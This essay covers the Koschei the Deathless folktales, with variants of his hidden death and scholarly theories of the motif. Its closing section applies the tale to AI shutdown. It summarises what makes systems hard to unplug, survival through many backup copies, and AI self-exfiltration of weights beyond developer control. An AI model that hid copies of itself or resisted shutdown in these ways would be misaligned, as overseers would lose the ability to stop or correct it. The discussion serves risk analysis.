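# Koschei the Deathless and his hidden death, read as a parable about guarding an off-switch

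## Who Koschei is and the family of tales he belongs to

Koschei the Deathless (in Russian Кощей Бессмертный, also spelled Koshchei or Kashchei) is a villain of East Slavic folktales, the tales of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. No weapon can kill him, because he keeps his death outside his body. Bowler's *Koshchei in Art and Legend* describes the best-known form, in which the death is in a needle, the needle in an egg, the egg in a duck, the duck in a hare and the hare in an iron chest, which lies under a green oak on Buyan, an island in the ocean. When someone opens the chest, the hare bolts, and if someone kills it, the duck comes out and tries to fly away. Whoever gets hold of the egg has power over Koschei. Some older tellings have a goose instead of the duck, and many have no needle.

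The comparison with artificial intelligence starts with how Koschei guards his death. An AI system's off-switch is any way people can stop it, from a button to the deletion of every copy, and some researchers argue that a capable enough system would have reason to keep people away from that switch. Koschei has hidden the one thing others can use to kill him where he thinks nobody will reach it, and he lies about where it is. The folklorists who studied him were mostly interested instead in where so odd an idea came from.

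### Afanasyev's collection and its villain

The standard texts come from Alexander Afanasyev, who published about six hundred Russian tales in eight volumes between 1855 and 1863. Santos Marinas (2024), in *Myth and Immortality in Russian Folktales*, notes that Afanasyev, unlike other collectors of the time, printed different variants, or recorded tellings, of the same tale and tried to keep the original language, sometimes including the dialect. Because he kept the variants separate, there is no single official Koschei story.

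Afanasyev worked mainly as an editor, and most of his texts came from other people's notes, many of them from the archive of the Russian Geographical Society and from the lexicographer Vladimir Dahl. Leonard Magnus, in an introduction to translated Russian tales that Standard Ebooks has republished, wrote that Afanasyev and his contemporaries took down songs and stories "from the lips of the peasants", but only some of them did. The tales usually passed through at least one educated person before they were printed, and Santos Marinas warns that the ideas and prejudices of nineteenth-century collectors may have coloured what they passed on.

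In these tales Koschei usually carries off a princess, or the hero's wife or mother, and holds her in his castle. He often wants to marry her, which makes him the hero's rival as well as his enemy. He looks like a bony old man or a skeleton. Following the Soviet folklorist Nikolai Novikov, Nazirov (1989) points out in *Истоки сюжета «Кащеева смерть в яйце»* ("The origins of the plot 'Kashchei's death in the egg'") that in some variants Koschei has daughters. He is fond of them but will not let them marry, and they conspire with the hero to kill him.

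The name Koschei may come from either of two words. One is *kost'*, "bone", which fits his skeletal appearance, so Santos Marinas translates the name as "He of the bones". The other is an Old Russian word *koshchei*, meaning a youth, captive or slave, from a Turkic word for slave that comes from *koš*, a camp. Max Vasmer, in his etymological dictionary of Russian, accepted both as separate words that happen to sound alike, and derived the fairy-tale villain's name from "bone". Others favour the "captive" origin, since in some tales the hero first meets Koschei in chains.

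Nazirov rejects the reading of Koschei as a captive. He thinks it rests on a poor translation and served Soviet critics who wanted a rebellious slave, a sort of Slavic Spartacus. He also argues that the name Koschei came too late to explain anything, because until the eighteenth century, he says, the villain was called Karachun, a name also used for the winter solstice and a murderous spirit. This last argument is weaker than he suggests, since his earliest source for Karachun, a book by Mikhail Popov from 1770–71, is itself from the eighteenth century. It shows that the villain had another name at that time, but not which name came first.

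Another theory makes Koschei a memory of Khan Konchak, a twelfth-century leader of the Polovtsians, a steppe people who fought and sometimes married the princes of Rus. The medieval *Tale of Igor's Campaign* calls Konchak a *koshchei*. A 2018 Kazakh television documentary added other parallels, linking the villain's greed for gold to the khan's charge of the camp's stores, "deathless" to Konchak's long life (he may have passed a hundred), and the egg to egg-shaped Turkic amulets that sometimes held arrowheads. The theory is speculation based on resemblances. People also told of lives hidden outside the body in places and centuries where Konchak was unknown, so he could at most be the source of the villain's name, not of the hidden death.

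### The plot of ATU 302

Folklorists classify international folktales by number in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther (ATU) index. Koschei's egg belongs to ATU 302, the tale of the ogre whose heart is in an egg. Antti Aarne designed the system in 1910 for European tales, Stith Thompson revised it in 1928 and 1961 and extended its coverage as far as India, and Hans-Jörg Uther published his own catalogue in 2004 (Uther 2024). Older works label this tale AT 302.

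*The Golden Bough* (James George Frazer, 1913), a comparative study of myth and ritual, contains the largest collection of examples in English, and most of those below come from it. The plot has five steps.

The tale begins when a being whom nothing can wound carries off a woman and locks her away. Her husband, suitor or son comes after her and finds that force is useless. In a story from Argyllshire, champions surprise a sleeping giant and cut off his head, but he puts it back on and runs after them.

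The captive then flatters her captor and asks where he keeps his life, and he lies, often twice. Her response to the lies varies. In one variant, Koschei's prisoner burns the broom in which he has claimed to keep his death, and so learns that he was lying. In another, she gilds it to show how much she honours him. A Scottish giant's captive dresses up the grey stone he has named and sets it in the best place in the cave. The giant sees it, concludes that she must be very fond of him, and tells her the truth after one more lie.

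The true answer is a chain of hiding places, and the villain usually reveals it believing that no one can use it against him. Punchkin, a magician in an Indian tale, tells a queen he holds captive that his life is in a green parrot under six jars of water in a distant jungle, guarded by thousands of genii. An ogress in a Bengali tale calls herself "practically immortal" while explaining how she can be killed. The Scottish giant's life lies beneath seven hides, seven sods and seven oak planks. He is one of the few to take a further precaution, since he will feel it, wherever he is, if anyone touches these coverings.

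After that the hero needs help, because the hiding place is out of human reach. In a Lithuanian variant he has earlier spared a dog, a hawk's chick and a crab. When he breaks the stone that holds the Soulless King's life, the dog catches the hare that jumps out, the young hawk catches the duck that flies out of the hare, and the crab fetches the egg, which has rolled into a lake. In other variants the hero can turn into animals himself. Dúchas' *Innéacs de sheanscéalta idirnáisiúnta*, the tale-type index of the Irish national folklore archive, summarises AT 302 as the tale of a youth who can become a lion or an ant, and adds that the motif of the ogre's heart in the egg sometimes appears alone.

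The last step is to destroy the object, which seldom happens all at once. Damage to the object also injures its owner's body. When the hero pulls the wings and legs off Punchkin's parrot, the magician's arms and legs drop off in turn. A person who holds the object can also bargain before destroying it. In an Arabian tale, a prince gets hold of the bottle that contains an ogress's life and makes her restore the eyes she has taken from forty queens. He means to give the bottle back, but it slips from his hand and she dies anyway.

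Thompson described the tale as popular from Ireland to India. He observed that the life tends to be hidden in a bird or an insect in Asia and in an egg in Europe. Frazer's examples fit this pattern fairly well, with parrots, starlings and bees in the Asian tales and many eggs in the European ones, but there are many exceptions. One group of Bengali ogres keeps all its lives in a single lemon, a Kashmiri ogre lives as long as a pillar of his veranda stands, and the lives of several Greek monsters depend on doves inside a wild boar.

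Two other European tales are especially close to Koschei's. The Serbian Baš Čelik, whom Frazer calls True Steel, keeps his strength in a bird inside the heart of a fox in a high mountain. When the captive wife presses him for the secret, he guesses that her husband is alive and coaching her, but he eventually tells her. The Norwegian giant with no heart in his body keeps it in an egg, in a duck, in a well, in a church, on an island in a lake. In the version in *The External Soul in Folk-Tales*, a chapter of Frazer's abridged edition, he begs for his life while the hero squeezes the egg, and he bursts when it breaks.

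### Frazer's external soul and its critics

Frazer came to these tales while trying to explain the Norse god Balder, whom nothing could kill except mistletoe. He proposed that Balder stood for an oak whose life was in the mistletoe growing on it. Readers would find the idea of a life outside the body strange, so he set out to show that people had once found it ordinary. He called such a life an external soul, a term still used today.

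In *The Golden Bough*, Frazer argues that early people could not think of life as an abstraction. They thought of it as a solid object of a certain size, which a person could see, handle, put in a box or smash. They believed it could keep the body alive from a distance, by a kind of sympathy, so it did not have to stay inside. Harming it would make its owner sicken, and destroying it would kill him. A man in danger might therefore take his soul out and leave it somewhere safer until the danger had passed. If he found somewhere perfectly safe, he might leave it there for good, and then nothing done to his body could kill him.

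This is an elegant account of the logic inside the tales, but Frazer also wanted to show that people had once believed their own lives could be hidden this way. Frazer, who wrote of "savages" in the language of his time, argued that folktales faithfully reflect the early mind, so that any idea common in them "must once have been an ordinary article of belief". That argument is weak, because people retell stories they like, and a good plot can spread to fifty countries without fifty peoples having separately believed it. In the tales, the hidden life is also a villain's secret that nobody else suspects, which would be odd if the belief were ordinary. Frazer's case for real belief has to rest on his other evidence, which was reports of customs and beliefs, some of them from Africa.

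Later scholars have mostly kept the term "external soul" and argued about the origin. Santos Marinas accepts that Koschei has an external soul and repeats Frazer's link with animistic belief. He also interprets the hero's burning of Koschei's body as the old Slavic rite of cremation, thought to be the only sure way of dealing with the restless dead.

The sharpest dispute is over the egg. Vladimir Toporov, a Soviet specialist in Slavic myth, read it as the cosmic egg from which the world hatches in many creation myths. On his reading, Koschei is a form of the Serpent of primeval chaos, and he dies when the hero breaks the egg because this lets the ordered world unfold. Nazirov rejects this with three good arguments. First, other tales put a plant, a burning log or an amulet in the egg's place, and no world hatches from any of these. Second, in some Russian variants, the egg explicitly holds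 Koschei's soul. Third, the egg in the creation myths opens from within, without a hero breaking it.

Nazirov's own theory is harder to credit. He supposes that hunters in the far north explained the polar night by a god of Winter and Death who stole a duck carrying the sun as its egg, and that finding the first wild egg of spring broke the god's power. In his account, the story lost the polar night and gained a stolen bride as it moved south, and later merged with a separate motif, the warrior's hidden second heart. He calls the original plot hypothetical and has no recorded version of it, only fragments from many peoples that would fit. To explain the hidden life itself, which is what needs explaining, he relies on the second-heart motif, and therefore on much the same material as Frazer.

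In *Death Objectified, Life Affirmed*, a thesis on the Russian tales and their English translations, Glassford (2018) starts from Koschei's death as an object rather than an event, and traces this to the anxieties of peasant life in the last decades of the tsars. This would fail as a theory of the motif's origins, since the motif is far older than the tsars, but it may help explain what Russian tellers made of it, because Koschei usually hides his death, while villains elsewhere hide their soul, heart or strength. Nazirov noticed the same reversal, pointing out that the egg really contains Koschei's life, which becomes his death in the hands of anyone who takes it.

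### How old the tale is

The Swedish folklorist Carl Wilhelm von Sydow dated ATU 302 to 1000 BCE or earlier. The earliest known written version is in a Swedish manuscript of 1702. Andreas Johns, a folklorist who has written on Koschei, allows that the oral tale may be much older than the manuscript, but the evidence supports little more than that possibility.

The best support for an early date is the Egyptian story of the Two Brothers, written down around 1300 BCE. A young man named Bata places his heart on the flower of an acacia. His wife tells Pharaoh to have the tree cut down, and Bata falls dead, until his brother finds the heart and revives him by putting it in a cup of water. The story has the hidden heart and the woman who gives it away, but Bata is the wronged hero, has abducted nobody, and comes back to life. Nazirov files it under a different number, AT 318. The story shows that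 the idea of a life kept outside the body is more than three thousand years old, but not how old the plot is.

Collecting more variants might not settle the matter. In *The Folktale*, Thompson describes how the folklorist Kurt Ranke compared the forms of more than a thousand versions of two neighbouring tales, the Dragon Slayer and the Two Brothers (a European tale, unrelated to the Egyptian one), and traced both to France. Thompson still thought it impossible to tell exactly how old they were. If Nazirov is right, Koschei does not appear in tales under that name until the eighteenth century.

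## Four Koschei tales and how he dies in each

Koschei's death does not always involve the egg. Three of the tales below are from Afanasyev's collection, given here with their numbers in modern editions: "Koschei the Deathless" (nos. 156–158, three variants), "Marya Morevna" (no. 159) and "The Frog Princess" (nos. 267–269). The other, about the stolen wife of Tsar Bel-Belianin, comes from an American book published in 1912.

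William Ralston translated Afanasyev's "Marya Morevna" and one variant of "Koschei the Deathless" in *Russian Fairy Tales* (1872). He kept as close to the Russian as he could, and wrote that he wanted something like an untouched photograph of the storyteller rather than an ideal portrait. His versions are therefore good for checking later ones, which are often freer.

### Koschei the Deathless

In the variant Ralston translated, Koschei carries off a queen, and two of her three sons disappear while looking for her. The youngest, Prince Ivan, finds a horse strong enough to carry him and climbs a mountain where Koschei keeps his captives in separate houses. A king's daughter in the nearest house warns him that Koschei is not mortal, and tells him to go on only if he can lift Koschei's sword, which weighs fifty poods, or about 800 kilograms. Ivan tosses it in the air, and in his mother's house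 he lifts a ball thirty times as heavy. This strength is no use against Koschei, and Ivan hides when Koschei comes home.

Koschei smells a Russian in the house and asks the queen whether her son has been there. She says he has been flying over Russia and still has the smell in his nose. Then she speaks to him fondly, asks about other things, and finally asks where his death is. He tells her the truth at once: it is in an egg, the egg is in a duck, the duck is in a hare, and the hare is in a casket under an oak. He mentions no needle. Only the queen lies in this conversation, and Koschei tells her his secret moments after voicing a correct suspicion.

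On the way to the oak, Ivan is starving, but he spares a wolf cub, a crow and a young pike when they or their parents beg him to. The pike, now grown, lies across the sea as a bridge. When Ivan opens the casket, the wolf runs down the hare, and the crow and her young bring back the duck. Ivan then drops the egg in the sea while washing it, and the pike fetches it. Nazirov thinks storytellers added this clumsy moment to give the fish a reason to be there. The form of the tale he considers older ended with a fish bringing up the egg.

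When Koschei next comes home, he complains of feeling unwell before Ivan even squeezes the egg. Ivan then squeezes it, and Koschei bends double. Ivan comes out and shows him the egg. Koschei falls to his knees and proposes that they be friends, with the whole world at their feet, but Ivan smashes the egg and Koschei dies.

Other tellings change most of these details. Ralston summarises one in which Koschei first claims that his death is in a broom, or in a fence, and his captive adorns both with gold. In this version the duck is inside a log floating on the sea. The prince passes the egg from hand to hand, which sends Koschei rushing from side to side of the room, and then breaks the egg. In another telling the hero kills Koschei by hitting him on the forehead with the egg. A variant of this last telling has a snake as the villain, and the hero strikes the blow with a small stone he finds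 in the yolk.

In a few Russian variants, nobody breaks the egg. The hero shows it to Koschei, who loses his strength, and the storyteller does not mention his death. Nazirov considers these variants the oldest form. In the myth he reconstructs, the winter god could not die because winter always comes back. The dating depends on that reconstruction, but the variants exist whether or not it is right, and in them possession of the egg is enough to defeat Koschei.

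### Marya Morevna

In this tale Koschei starts out as a prisoner, and there is no egg. Marya Morevna is a princess who destroys whole armies. After marrying Prince Ivan she leaves for war again, puts him in charge of the house, and forbids him to look into one closet. He looks as soon as she has gone. Koschei is hanging there in twelve chains and says he has not eaten or drunk for ten years. Ivan pities him and gives him three buckets of water. The third restores Koschei's old strength, and he snaps all twelve chains, flies out of the window as a whirlwind, and seizes Marya Morevna on the road.

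Ralston's translation does not explain how Koschei came to be in the closet. A Belarusian tale cited by Nazirov may explain it: a warrior woman called Marya-Maryana rejects Koschei's proposal, beats his army and takes him captive. In one of Ralston's variants, Koschei has instead been boiling in a cauldron of pitch for fifteen years, lured there by the heroine's beauty. In a version by Fedor Kabrenov, a storyteller from Pudozh in north-western Russia, Ivan frees him by pressing a button. In the closet version, Marya Morevna had kept Koschei harmless for ten years without killing him, and he escaped only because someone who did not know what he was felt sorry for him.

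Ivan finds his wife and runs away with her three times. Each time, Koschei's horse stumbles, tells him what has happened, and says there is no hurry. The first time, it says they could sow wheat, wait for it to ripen, grind it, bake five pies and eat them, and still catch the pair. The second time, it says they could grow barley, brew beer, get drunk and sleep it off first. Koschei spares Ivan both times in return for the water. The third time, he chops Ivan to pieces, seals the pieces in a barrel and throws it into the sea. Ivan's three brothers-in-law, who are both men and birds (a falcon, an eagle and a raven), use one magic water to join the pieces and another to bring him back to life.

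Marya Morevna now waits for a good moment and asks Koschei where he got his horse, the first time anyone in the tale tries to get a secret out of him. He tells her that it came from Baba Yaga, the witch of many Russian tales, who lives beyond a river of fire. She gave it to him as a foal for herding her mares for three days without losing one. He also explains how to cross the river, by waving a handkerchief that makes a bridge. Marya Morevna steals the handkerchief and gives it to Ivan.

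Baba Yaga has eleven human heads on poles around her house and a twelfth pole ready for Ivan. Her mares scatter every day, but birds, wild beasts and bees drive them home because Ivan spared a chick, a lion cub and a hive on his way there. A bee then advises him to steal a miserable colt from the stable and leave at night. He crosses the river of fire and waves the handkerchief behind him too few times, so a thin bridge remains. Baba Yaga falls through it into the fire.

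The colt grows into a horse faster than Koschei's. Koschei asks his own horse once more whether they can catch the runaways, and it answers that God alone knows. Koschei goes after them anyway. As he is about to cut Ivan down, Ivan's horse kicks him and cracks his skull, and Ivan finishes him off with a club. Then Ivan burns the body and scatters the ashes. In Ralston's wording, Koschei is dead before he reaches the pyre, so he dies from the kick and the club rather than the fire.

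Although Koschei is called "the Deathless", he dies here much as anyone would, and nobody in the tale remarks on it. Johns counts death by horse as a separate form of the tale, found among Slavic and Hungarian storytellers, in which the hero's horse either tramples Koschei or persuades Koschei's mount to throw him. This form is too widespread to be just the result of storytellers forgetting the hidden egg. A related tale, "The Three Sons-in-Law", does give some support to the idea that the egg dropped out of the story, because there Marya Morevna learns both where Koschei keeps his life and where he got his horse. The horse has taken the egg's place in the plot. It is Koschei's decisive advantage, his captive gets him to explain it, and the hero goes a long way, with animals to help him, to take that advantage away.

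### The Frog Princess

The needle is best known from a tale in which Koschei hardly appears. Dorfman's retelling, *The Tsarevna Frog*, opens with a ruler who orders his three sons to shoot arrows and find their wives wherever the arrows land. The youngest son, Ivan, shoots his into a marsh and has to marry a frog. She is really Vasilisa the Wise, a woman under a spell, and she can take off her frog skin. When Ivan sees her as a woman, he burns the skin to keep her that way. She tells him that she would have been his for good if he had waited a little longer, but now he must look for her at Koschei's home in a distant kingdom.

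In Afanasyev's no. 269, the third of his three texts, Baba Yaga is on Ivan's side and tells him where Koschei's death is hidden. It is on the tip of a needle, inside an egg, inside a duck, inside a hare, inside a chest at the top of a tall oak, which Koschei guards like his own eye. Nobody asks Koschei about his death, so his captive Vasilisa doesn't coax the secret out of him and he tells no lies about it. The tale includes no explanation of how Baba Yaga knows.

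Ivan has again spared some animals on his way, and they help him. Koschei is supposed to take great care of the oak, but he does nothing while a bear uproots it. The chest smashes, and another hare catches the hare that runs out. A drake strikes the duck, and a pike brings the egg back from the sea. Ivan breaks the egg, takes out the needle and snaps off its tip. Koschei throws himself about in every direction and dies.

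None of the egg tales that Ralston translates or summarises in his chapter on Koschei has a needle, so the detail was probably uncommon in the nineteenth century. We can't conclude that it originated in No. 269, because a printed text shows only that somebody was already telling the story that way. The needle's rarity is also a problem for the theory that traces the egg to Turkic amulets with arrowheads inside, since most of the older tales have nothing sharp in the egg.

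### Tsarevich Petr and the Wizard

The tale of Tsar Bel-Belianin's wife appears in *Russian Wonder Tales* (1912), a collection by the American diplomat Post Wheeler. The TV Tropes page *Tsarevich Petr and the Wizard* lists it as a tale in Afanasyev's and Ralston's books as well, but Ralston has no tale of that title. He does summarise the variant with the broom and the fence, and also a tale called "Prince Arikad", in which a whirlwind steals the queen, and her son climbs a mountain with iron hooks and lowers her and three other women on a rope made of strips of hide. In Afanasyev's "The Three Kingdoms" (no. 129), a whirlwind carries off the wife of a tsar called Bel Belianin. All these elements turn up in Wheeler's tale, with Koschei in the whirlwind's role. Wheeler, or someone before him, seems to have combined a tale about a whirlwind with a tale about an egg.

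A copy posted online as *Tzarevich Petr and the Wizard* (2019) has the whole story. Koschei has taken the tsar's wife, and after three weeks of discussion the tsar's counsellors advise him to marry again, because no ordinary means can kill Koschei. They say he keeps his life outside his body, in a place only he knows. The whole court therefore knows that his life is hidden, but not where.

The tsar's two elder sons turn back after ferrymen cut off a hand from each of them, and a foot from one, as the fare. The youngest, Petr, kills the ferrymen, climbs the mountain with iron claws on his hands and feet, and finds his mother in a palace of pearl. An enormous snake lies in a ring around the garden with its tail in its mouth. Petr puts it to sleep with herb smoke and climbs over it.

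When Koschei comes home, the tsaritsa tells him that he has many enemies and that she fears for his life. He tells her not to worry, because he keeps his life in the broom beside the door. Once he has left, Petr and his mother cover the broom with jewels. Koschei is touched the next day, but says he was only testing her and that his life is really in the garden hedge. They cover the whole hedge in gold. Now certain that she loves him, he tells her that his life is in an egg, inside a duck, inside a hare that nests in a hollow log floating on a pond on the island of Buyan.

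Koschei's lies are a test of loyalty, and not a bad one in principle, since a captive who wanted him dead might be expected to burn the broom. But the test can only catch someone who acts on his first answer. A patient enemy would decorate the broom just as a loving wife would, and the tsaritsa learns from his two trials what he wants to see.

Petr rescues a bear, an otter and a hawk from traps and accidents, and puts a stranded pike back in the water. The bear breaks the log open, the otter kills the hare, and the hawk seizes the duck. The egg falls into the sea, the pike retrieves it in its mouth, and Petr carries it across the water in his belt. Koschei suspects nothing during any of this. The snake guards the palace, but the egg has no guard except the animals around it.

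The egg begins to affect Koschei when he and Petr are in the same room. Petr squeezes it very slightly, and the light in Koschei's eyes dims. He tosses it from his right hand to his left, and Koschei flies from one corner to the other. Koschei still tries to reach him with a sword. Petr throws the egg on the floor, Koschei falls dead, and the snake vanishes. As in "Marya Morevna", the hero burns the body and scatters the ashes.

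### The popular version

The table sets the four tales side by side, using Ralston's variant of "Koschei the Deathless" and no. 269 of "The Frog Princess".

| Tale | Where his death is | How the hero learns the secret | Who helps | What kills Koschei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koschei the Deathless | Egg, duck, hare, casket under an oak | The hero's captive mother asks, and Koschei answers truthfully at once | Wolf, crow, pike | The hero smashes the egg |
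| Marya Morevna | No hiding place | The hero's captive wife asks where Koschei got his horse | Brothers-in-law, birds, beasts, bees | A horse's kick and a club |
| The Frog Princess | Tip of a needle, egg, duck, hare, chest up an oak | Baba Yaga tells him | Bear, hare, drake, pike | The hero snaps the needle |
| Tsarevich Petr and the Wizard | Egg, duck, hare, floating log on Buyan | The hero's captive mother asks, and Koschei lies twice before telling the truth | Bear, otter, hawk, pike | The hero breaks the egg on the floor |

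The usual modern summary puts Koschei's death in a needle, inside an egg, a duck, a hare and an iron chest, under a green oak on the island of Buyan. None of these tales matches this summary. "The Frog Princess" has the needle, but its chest is up in the tree. "Koschei the Deathless" has the casket under the oak but no needle. The tale of Petr includes Buyan, but a log replaces both the chest and the oak. The summary seems to combine the most memorable details from several tales, though a variant somewhere may have them all.

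Four tales are too few to show how common each detail was, but Nazirov writes that the egg is usually in a duck and sometimes in another water bird. The hare, the oak and the chest were familiar enough for storytellers to use them for other purposes. In one tale that Ralston summarises, the same series of oak, chest, hare, duck and egg holds a queen's lost love for a young man named Ivan. A friendly witch has the egg served to the queen at dinner, and when she eats it she loves him again.

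Koschei gives his famous false answers about where his death is hidden in only one of the four tales, and in "Koschei the Deathless" he gives them in some variants but not others. In three of the four, he reveals the thing that will destroy him to a woman he is holding prisoner, because she asks him kindly. Animals help the hero in every tale because he spared or rescued them earlier, without knowing he would need their help.

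*Koshei the Deathless*, a recent interview in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, gives some idea of what people remember of these tales. A woman in Boston who spent the first half of her life in Russia describes a dark wizard who could separate his mortality from himself. She says it was usually in a needle, in an egg, in a duck, which was in something else, "and so on and so forth", like a set of nesting dolls. To defeat him, you had to find his death. She doesn't mention a prisoner, questions or lies, but the interview was short and she may well have known more than she told. The needle comes first in her account, perhaps because "The Frog Princess" is a favourite children's story in Russia, and Alexei Tolstoy's widely read Soviet retelling kept the needle.

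## What writers on AI have made of Koschei and of hidden lives like his

Nobody seems to have used Koschei in writing about AI systems that avoid being turned off. Searches for "Koschei" and "Кощей" in late 2026 found no examples on the open web, in the news or among research preprints. Some targeted LessWrong (a forum that has long discussed the dangers of AI), the Russian technology site Habr and the newsletter platform Substack. The searches did not cover the spellings Koshchei and Kashchei, or target the Effective Altruism Forum, Astral Codex Ten or Hacker News, so someone may well have made the comparison in a comment there.

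The searches mostly returned pages about folklore. A typical one, Ancient Origins' *A Slavic Legend of Immortality*, describes Koschei as so terrified of death that he made mistakes, the worst of them an imperfect spell to protect himself. Neither the terror nor the spell plays any part in "Marya Morevna" or "The Frog Princess", though this account could easily be turned into a warning about AI.

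Charles Stross's story "A Colder War" (2000) borrows Koschei's name for a Soviet weapons project whose weapon is a sleeping monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. The name fits because nobody knows how to kill the monster, but it is a living creature rather than an AI, and its life is not hidden in an egg.

### Horcruxes and phylacteries

Writers on AI do use two similar ideas from modern fantasy. In J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels, a horcrux is an object in which a wizard has hidden part of his soul so that he cannot fully die while the object survives. The villain, Voldemort, makes several. In the game Dungeons & Dragons, an undead wizard called a lich keeps its soul in a container called a phylactery and comes back if someone destroys its body.

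The horcrux that comes up in discussions of AI is the diary that Voldemort enchanted as a schoolboy named Tom Riddle, which writes back to anyone who writes in it. Mind Matters' *Ginny Weasley Teaches Us About the Danger of AI Chatbots for Children* (2026) compares chatbots to this diary, because a lonely girl tells it her secrets and comes to treat it as a friend. *The Diary Has A Premium Tier* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that a chatbot should routinely send people with troubles back to their friends and family, not only in a crisis. In both pieces the soul at risk is the user's, whereas Koschei's egg protects Koschei. Neither piece compares horcruxes to spare copies of an AI.

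A closer parallel is Hexanomicon's *Phylactery*, a page of documentation for an AI agent project, which gives that name to the database that holds the agent's memory and calls it "the source of immortality". If the agent crashes, its operators can restore it from there. As in the folktale, the body can be lost while the life is stored somewhere else. But the developers put the life there themselves, as an ordinary backup against accidents, and they have published a description of where it is. Whoever runs the system can presumably also delete the database.

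In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, LaBossiere (2026) imagines a disaster with "AI as undead", in which people might use AI the way players and villains use the undead in Dungeons & Dragons. His comparison does not involve a hidden life like Koschei's.

A more useful case for the off-switch is a novel that isn't about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online between 2010 and 2015. His Voldemort has made so many horcruxes, in such remote places, that nobody could find them all. One is on a space probe leaving the solar system. Harry beats him without finding any of them. Killing Voldemort's body would only let him return in another, so Harry cuts off his hands, stuns him, erases most of his memories and turns him into a jewel that fits on a ring. The horcruxes still exist, but they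 are useless to Voldemort as long as he is alive.

Marya Morevna used much the same method when she chained Koschei up, and it worked only until he escaped. It would work less well on software, because locking up one copy of an AI model would not stop the others. Yudkowsky's horcruxes matter only once Voldemort dies, but anyone with a backup of a model can start it while the original is still running.

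### One egg or many copies

Koschei has only one egg. The chest, the hare and the duck make it harder to reach, but once it breaks he has no other protection.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that someone who wanted to live forever would do better with copies. Anything with even a small chance of being destroyed each year will almost certainly be destroyed in the end. But if five copies are kept in separate places, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all five that year is one in 100,000.

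No fixed number of copies is enough for eternity, because a year in which all of them are lost, however unlikely, will eventually come. But the number can grow slowly. Suppose the owner starts with five copies, replaces any losses each year, and adds two more copies whenever the total time survived grows tenfold. The risk of losing everything in the first nine years is about nine in 100,000. The next ninety years add a tenth of that, and the following nine hundred add a tenth of what the ninety did. Over unlimited time the total risk is about one in 10,000, and after a million years the owner needs only seventeen copies.

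These figures are invented, and they depend heavily on the losses being independent. That is a fair assumption for fires and floods in different countries, but a poor one for a determined pursuer, who may find the locations of all the copies in one set of records or get them from one person. Koschei told a prisoner his secret when she asked, and if he had owned seventeen eggs, he could have told her about all of them.

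Copies also make it less clear what counts as death. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two conscious AI neighbours who each get an expensive backup once a year. If one were destroyed eleven months after her last backup, her friends could have her restored, but she would lose those eleven months. He concludes that "death" and "same person" would become matters of degree. Any AI system restored from an old copy, conscious or not, would also lose its recent memories.

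### What makes a system hard to unplug

Two posts about real AI systems make the point of the folktale without the folktale. Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can’t we just unplug it?* after a visit to the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked him exactly that. He deliberately put aside the question of whether an AI system would want to stay on, which belongs to the theory of shutdown avoidance, and asked what makes any system hard to turn off. He called this quality "un-unpluggability" and listed six properties that contribute to it, with examples mostly from outside AI:

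- Rapidity: the system becomes powerful before anyone can react, like a flash flood.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its power or its harmful aims until too late, as in a coup by trusted officers.
- Robustness: it has no single part whose failure would stop it, like the internet.
- Dependence: turning it off would hurt people who rely on it, as with a large bank.
- Defence: it can fight back or threaten to, like an army.
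- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, like an invasive weed.

Sourbut does not claim the list is complete. Enough of any one of the six properties could make a system very hard to stop. He gives expansionism special attention because it often brings the others with it. Something that doubles at a steady rate is easy to overlook at first and then seems to grow suddenly, and its many copies make it robust.

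The most useful part of the post explains why developers themselves might give a system some of these properties. Software engineers treat a "single point of failure" as a serious design flaw, and they plan for someone literally pulling out a plug. Companies that compete for customers want their products to be reliable and widely used. An AI system could therefore become robust, and people could come to depend on it, even if it had no goal of surviving. Sourbut thought that developers had less reason to want imperceptibility, defence and expansionism, and that these were more likely to come later, from systems that understood their own situation.

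Koschei's egg is a very bad design by the engineers' standard, because it is a single point of failure and its main protection is that nobody knows where it is. Sourbut doesn't discuss Koschei, and he mentions the difficulty of locating each point of failure only for systems that have several.

Of the six properties, Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought that emotional attachment might matter as much as money. People who regard an AI system as a friend or partner may object to anyone turning it off. Dependence differs from the other properties because it may leave the switch within easy reach but give some people a reason not to press it, and perhaps to stop others from pressing it. This is why Sourbut asks who the "we" is in "can't we just unplug it?" A commenter on the post predicted that societies would come to rely so heavily on narrow AI systems that pulling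 the plug would be unthinkable, even if everyone agreed there was a 1% chance that someone or something would use those systems to wipe out humanity.

Sourbut's examples show that stopping such systems is difficult or expensive, but not that it is impossible. Governments do close large banks, and they sometimes prepare by arranging for another bank to take over the accounts. He suggests similar planning for AI, among other measures. He offered no remedy for robustness, and his general advice was to avoid building systems that nobody can unplug.

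### Copies that nobody can recall

Jan Leike made a narrower argument, closer to the hidden egg, in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, which he wrote in 2023 while working at OpenAI. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it up, to a server outside its developer's control. Leike saw this as a future risk because he thought the best models of the time were still bad at the dangerous tasks that researchers had begun to test.

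Leike starts by defining control. A developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it to another server or delete it. A developer with that control can stop a model when it notices the model causing harm. This limits further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. For the near future, Leike suggests simply checking whether the model is running on the developer's own servers.

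If the model is running on someone else's server, the developer has to ask the server's owner for help, and the owner may refuse or not answer. Legally owning the model doesn't help much if it has to be stopped urgently. Even a helpful owner can delete only the copies on that server, and the model would survive if the developer missed a single copy elsewhere. Copies are so easy to make and so hard to track down that Leike thought an escape would probably be impossible to reverse.

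Leike concluded that if a model is able to escape, its developer needs good evidence that it will not seriously try. He did not say that such a model would choose to escape. The argument applies mainly to models whose weights a company keeps private, because a developer that publishes the weights lets anyone have a copy and so gives up this kind of control from the start.

Leike was more moderate about what would happen after an escape. The model would probably fall behind newer ones, because training a better model takes a great deal of computing power and skill. It might settle into earning enough to pay for its servers, perhaps through crime. He thought this could cause a lot of chaos but not necessarily a catastrophe. He also noticed that good security makes escape less likely but means that any model that does escape will be more capable, and so able to do more harm.

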